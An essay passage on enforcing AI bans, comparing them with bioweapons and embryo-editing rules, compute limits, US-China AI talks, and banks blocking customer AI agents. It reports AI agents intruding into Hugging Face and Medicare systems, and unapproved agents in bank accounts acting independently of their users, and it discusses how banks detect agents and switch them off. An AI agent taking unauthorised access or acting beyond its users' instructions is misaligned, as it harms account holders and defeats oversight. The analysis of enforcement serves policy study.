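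The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three depositary governments, but it secretly expanded its own weapons programme. The programme employed tens of thousands of people and did much of its work through Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments had suspicions they could not prove, and they learned the scale of the programme only from a defector in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak. Two years later, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues showed in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the facility.

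A government that wanted to cheat could therefore do so for about 17 years. Most countries do not seem to have cheated, but it is hard to know how much of that was due to the treaty. The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty existed, partly because it had nuclear weapons and saw little military use for biological ones. An AI ban would ask countries to give up something far more valuable. But training a leading AI model would be much harder to hide than a fermenter.

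Limits on editing human embryos come from national laws and professional norms, not from a treaty with inspectors. In 2015, the organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until scientists had dealt with the safety problems and there was broad social agreement. In a 2020 survey, the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and her colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy.

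In November 2018, the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. The rules had failed to stop a small team with fairly ordinary equipment, and nobody could undo the changes, which the girls might pass on to their children. A Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan. The same experiment produced a third child, but no other team announced such a birth in the years that followed.

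Norms and the threat of punishment seem to have worked reasonably well against embryo editing, despite He Jiankui's breach. But few people wanted to do what he did. Parents at risk of passing on a disease can usually avoid it by having embryos tested, so editing offers most of them very little. Millions of people already want AI agents, and running one is about as hard to detect as editing an embryo. The same mixture of laws and disapproval would therefore probably stop far fewer people.

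### Large data centres and small copies

Training a leading model is hard to hide because it takes so much equipment. Aguirre suggests a limit of 10²⁷ operations. A million chips that each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second would reach it in about 29 days. Including cooling, each chip uses somewhat more than a kilowatt, so a million would need more than a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Satellites can photograph a site that size, an electricity company has to supply it, and very few companies make the chips. With 100,000 chips, training would take 290 days and still need more than 100 megawatts.

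Lower limits are much harder to police. The American pause would start at 10²⁵ operations, which 1,000 of the same chips could reach in 290 days using little more than a megawatt of power. Those chips would fit in an ordinary office building. Inspectors could ask chipmakers for sales records, but they would have far more buildings to visit.

A fixed limit on computing power also becomes less effective as researchers find better methods. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁷ operations to train today would take 10²⁵ in about four and a half years. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit, until they had to inspect office buildings, or else restrict the research itself, which is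 harder to detect by satellite than a large data center.

A trained model is just a file. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Somebody could copy it in a little over two hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Training the model takes thousands of expensive chips, but running a copy takes perhaps eight, which anyone can rent by the hour.

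Many developers publish their models for anyone to download. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that these open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. If that continues, a government that finds a dangerous ability in a closed model has about four months before something similar is available to everyone, though the lag is an average over many tests and could be longer for that ability. A recall like Marcus's could work for closed models, because the company that runs a model can switch it off, but nobody can recall an open model from every computer that has downloaded it. A ban on training could stop both open and closed developers, but only if their governments joined it.

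| Activity | Could outsiders detect it? | Who wants to do it? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using autonomous weapons | Seldom, because the same drone can work with or without an operator | Many armies | Falling; the UN human rights office fears that criminals and armed groups will get them |
| Making biological weapons | Seldom, because ordinary laboratories can hide the work | Few armies | Moderate for a government |
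| Editing embryos for pregnancy | Usually only after a birth | Very few doctors and parents | Within reach of a small team |
| Training a leading AI model | Usually, at today's scale | The largest technology companies and several governments | Very high |
| Running a copied model as an agent | Hardly ever | Millions of people and businesses | Low |

Governments could therefore enforce a ban on training superintelligence much more easily than a ban on using agents. But inspectors who found a large data centre would still have to learn whether the company was training a forbidden model, training a permitted one, or running agents for its customers. In July 2026, OpenAI had full access to its own records but did not find evidence that its agents had attacked Hugging Face until a week after Hugging Face had shut them out.

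### What Washington and Beijing are discussing

A government that stopped its own companies from training powerful models would want to know that its rivals had stopped too. An international ban would therefore need at least the United States and China, and neither is negotiating one.

China's commerce ministry said that China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). When President Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, both governments announced further talks and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents.

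The United States and China used different names for the subject of their dialogue. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes a White House statement about a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a Chinese one about an "AI Dialogue". President Trump dislikes the term AI, so his administration calls all AI super intelligence. In Sanders's bill, superintelligence means a machine that nobody has built, while in the White House's usage it could include a spam filter. Negotiators would have to agree on a definition before they could ban superintelligence.

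The planned US-China channel for AI incidents is modest but could be useful. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests that one side might notify the other when an agent gains unauthorised access to websites in either country. Each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, because it can pass on only what it knows. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. OpenAI waited 30 days after discovering the Medicare intrusion to tell Australia, a US ally, and a hotline between governments would have shortened that delay only if OpenAI had told Washington sooner.

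On 11 November, the Russian state outlet Sputnik quoted US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the United States and China expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). Such an exchange would help inspectors under any future agreement, but it would not oblige anyone to hold back a model that fails those tests.

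After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that month, Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This resembles the functional definition in the weapons talks but is much looser. Nobody has said what makes an operation major, and a single drone strike might not qualify. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the meeting. It also quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation", though he told Fox News that both leaders wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

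The United States is also trying to limit Chinese AI without an agreement. On 16 November it tightened restrictions on advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. This may slow Chinese training, but it could make a later treaty harder to enforce. Bessent said China was ordering few of the American chips it could still buy under licence while it tried to build its own. Inspectors could trace American chips through sales records, but they would need China's help to trace Chinese ones.

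### How the banks shut agents out

In October 2026, several American banks imposed their own bans on AI agents, and these bans offer the first real evidence about enforcement. Meta had recently launched Muse, a personal assistant, and customers were giving agents their banking passwords. JPMorgan Chase announced its ban on outside agents on 13 October. Three days later, Citigroup said outside agents could not log in or make transactions, and the brokerage Charles Schwab said it was blocking them. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026) describes what each bank did.

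The banks mostly distinguished between reading an account and acting on it, and none of them needed a general definition of autonomy. A customer can still let an approved service see her balance and transactions, but an outside agent may not move her money. Like the diplomats in Geneva, the banks found it easier to name the dangerous functions than to say which machines were autonomous.

An agent that breaks the rule is harder to recognise. If it logs in with a customer's password, it has her permissions and leaves no separate record, so the bank sees only the customer. Banks can look for unusual behaviour, but even a low error rate could lock out many customers. Suppose a bank has 10 million logins a day, 1,000 of them by agents, and its detector catches 90 per cent of the agent logins and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the customer logins. It would block 900 agent logins and about 10,000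 customer logins, so more than nine in ten of the blocked logins would be by people.

Banks found unapproved agents working inside customers' accounts, some acting independently of their users' instructions, according to Mother Jones' *Banks are struggling to protect customers from their own AI agents* (2026), which relays Axios. Other agents telephoned or messaged customer service centres. According to Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts*, a banking source told Reuters that banks usually spot and block transactions by agents that use customers' passwords, and there were no confirmed reports of customers losing money. Morgan Stanley, which also began blocking outside agents, said it had not seen any rogue ones.

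Schwab blocks 10 to 20 attempts a week by AI agents to move clients' money, but that count includes only the attempts it noticed. A bank could estimate how many it misses by sending test agents to dummy accounts and counting how many get in.

Under terms that took effect on 24 November, Wells Fargo instead lets customers use agents at their own risk and treats everything an agent does as authorised by the customer. JPMorgan will add a similar clause in January 2027. These terms are easy to enforce because the bank can refuse a refund without having to detect the agent. But they protect the bank more than the customer, who may be the person least able to judge whether the agent is safe.

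The banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. An agent could move a household's spare cash from a current account paying 0.1 per cent to one paying more than 3 per cent. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest, and paying 3 per cent on that money would cost them about $47 billion a year, according to The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts* (2026). The worries about security are real, but enforcing this ban also protects the banks' income, whereas a ban on developing AI would have to rely on companies and governments that expect it to cost them money.

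The same banks allow agents in their own systems and regulate them. All the major American banks use agents, in areas such as payments and wealth management. Several have recently limited how long their agents can work and blocked their access to passwords and activity records, according to a Reuters report carried by The News International, *S banks go on the defensive for tighter controls against AI agents* (2026). They are also reviewing switches that would cut off an agent and identify any processes it had started. A bank can do this because it issued the agent's credentials and knows where the agent is running. Even so, switching an agent off can interrupt loan processing or fraud detection, so the banks are testing ways to continue without it.
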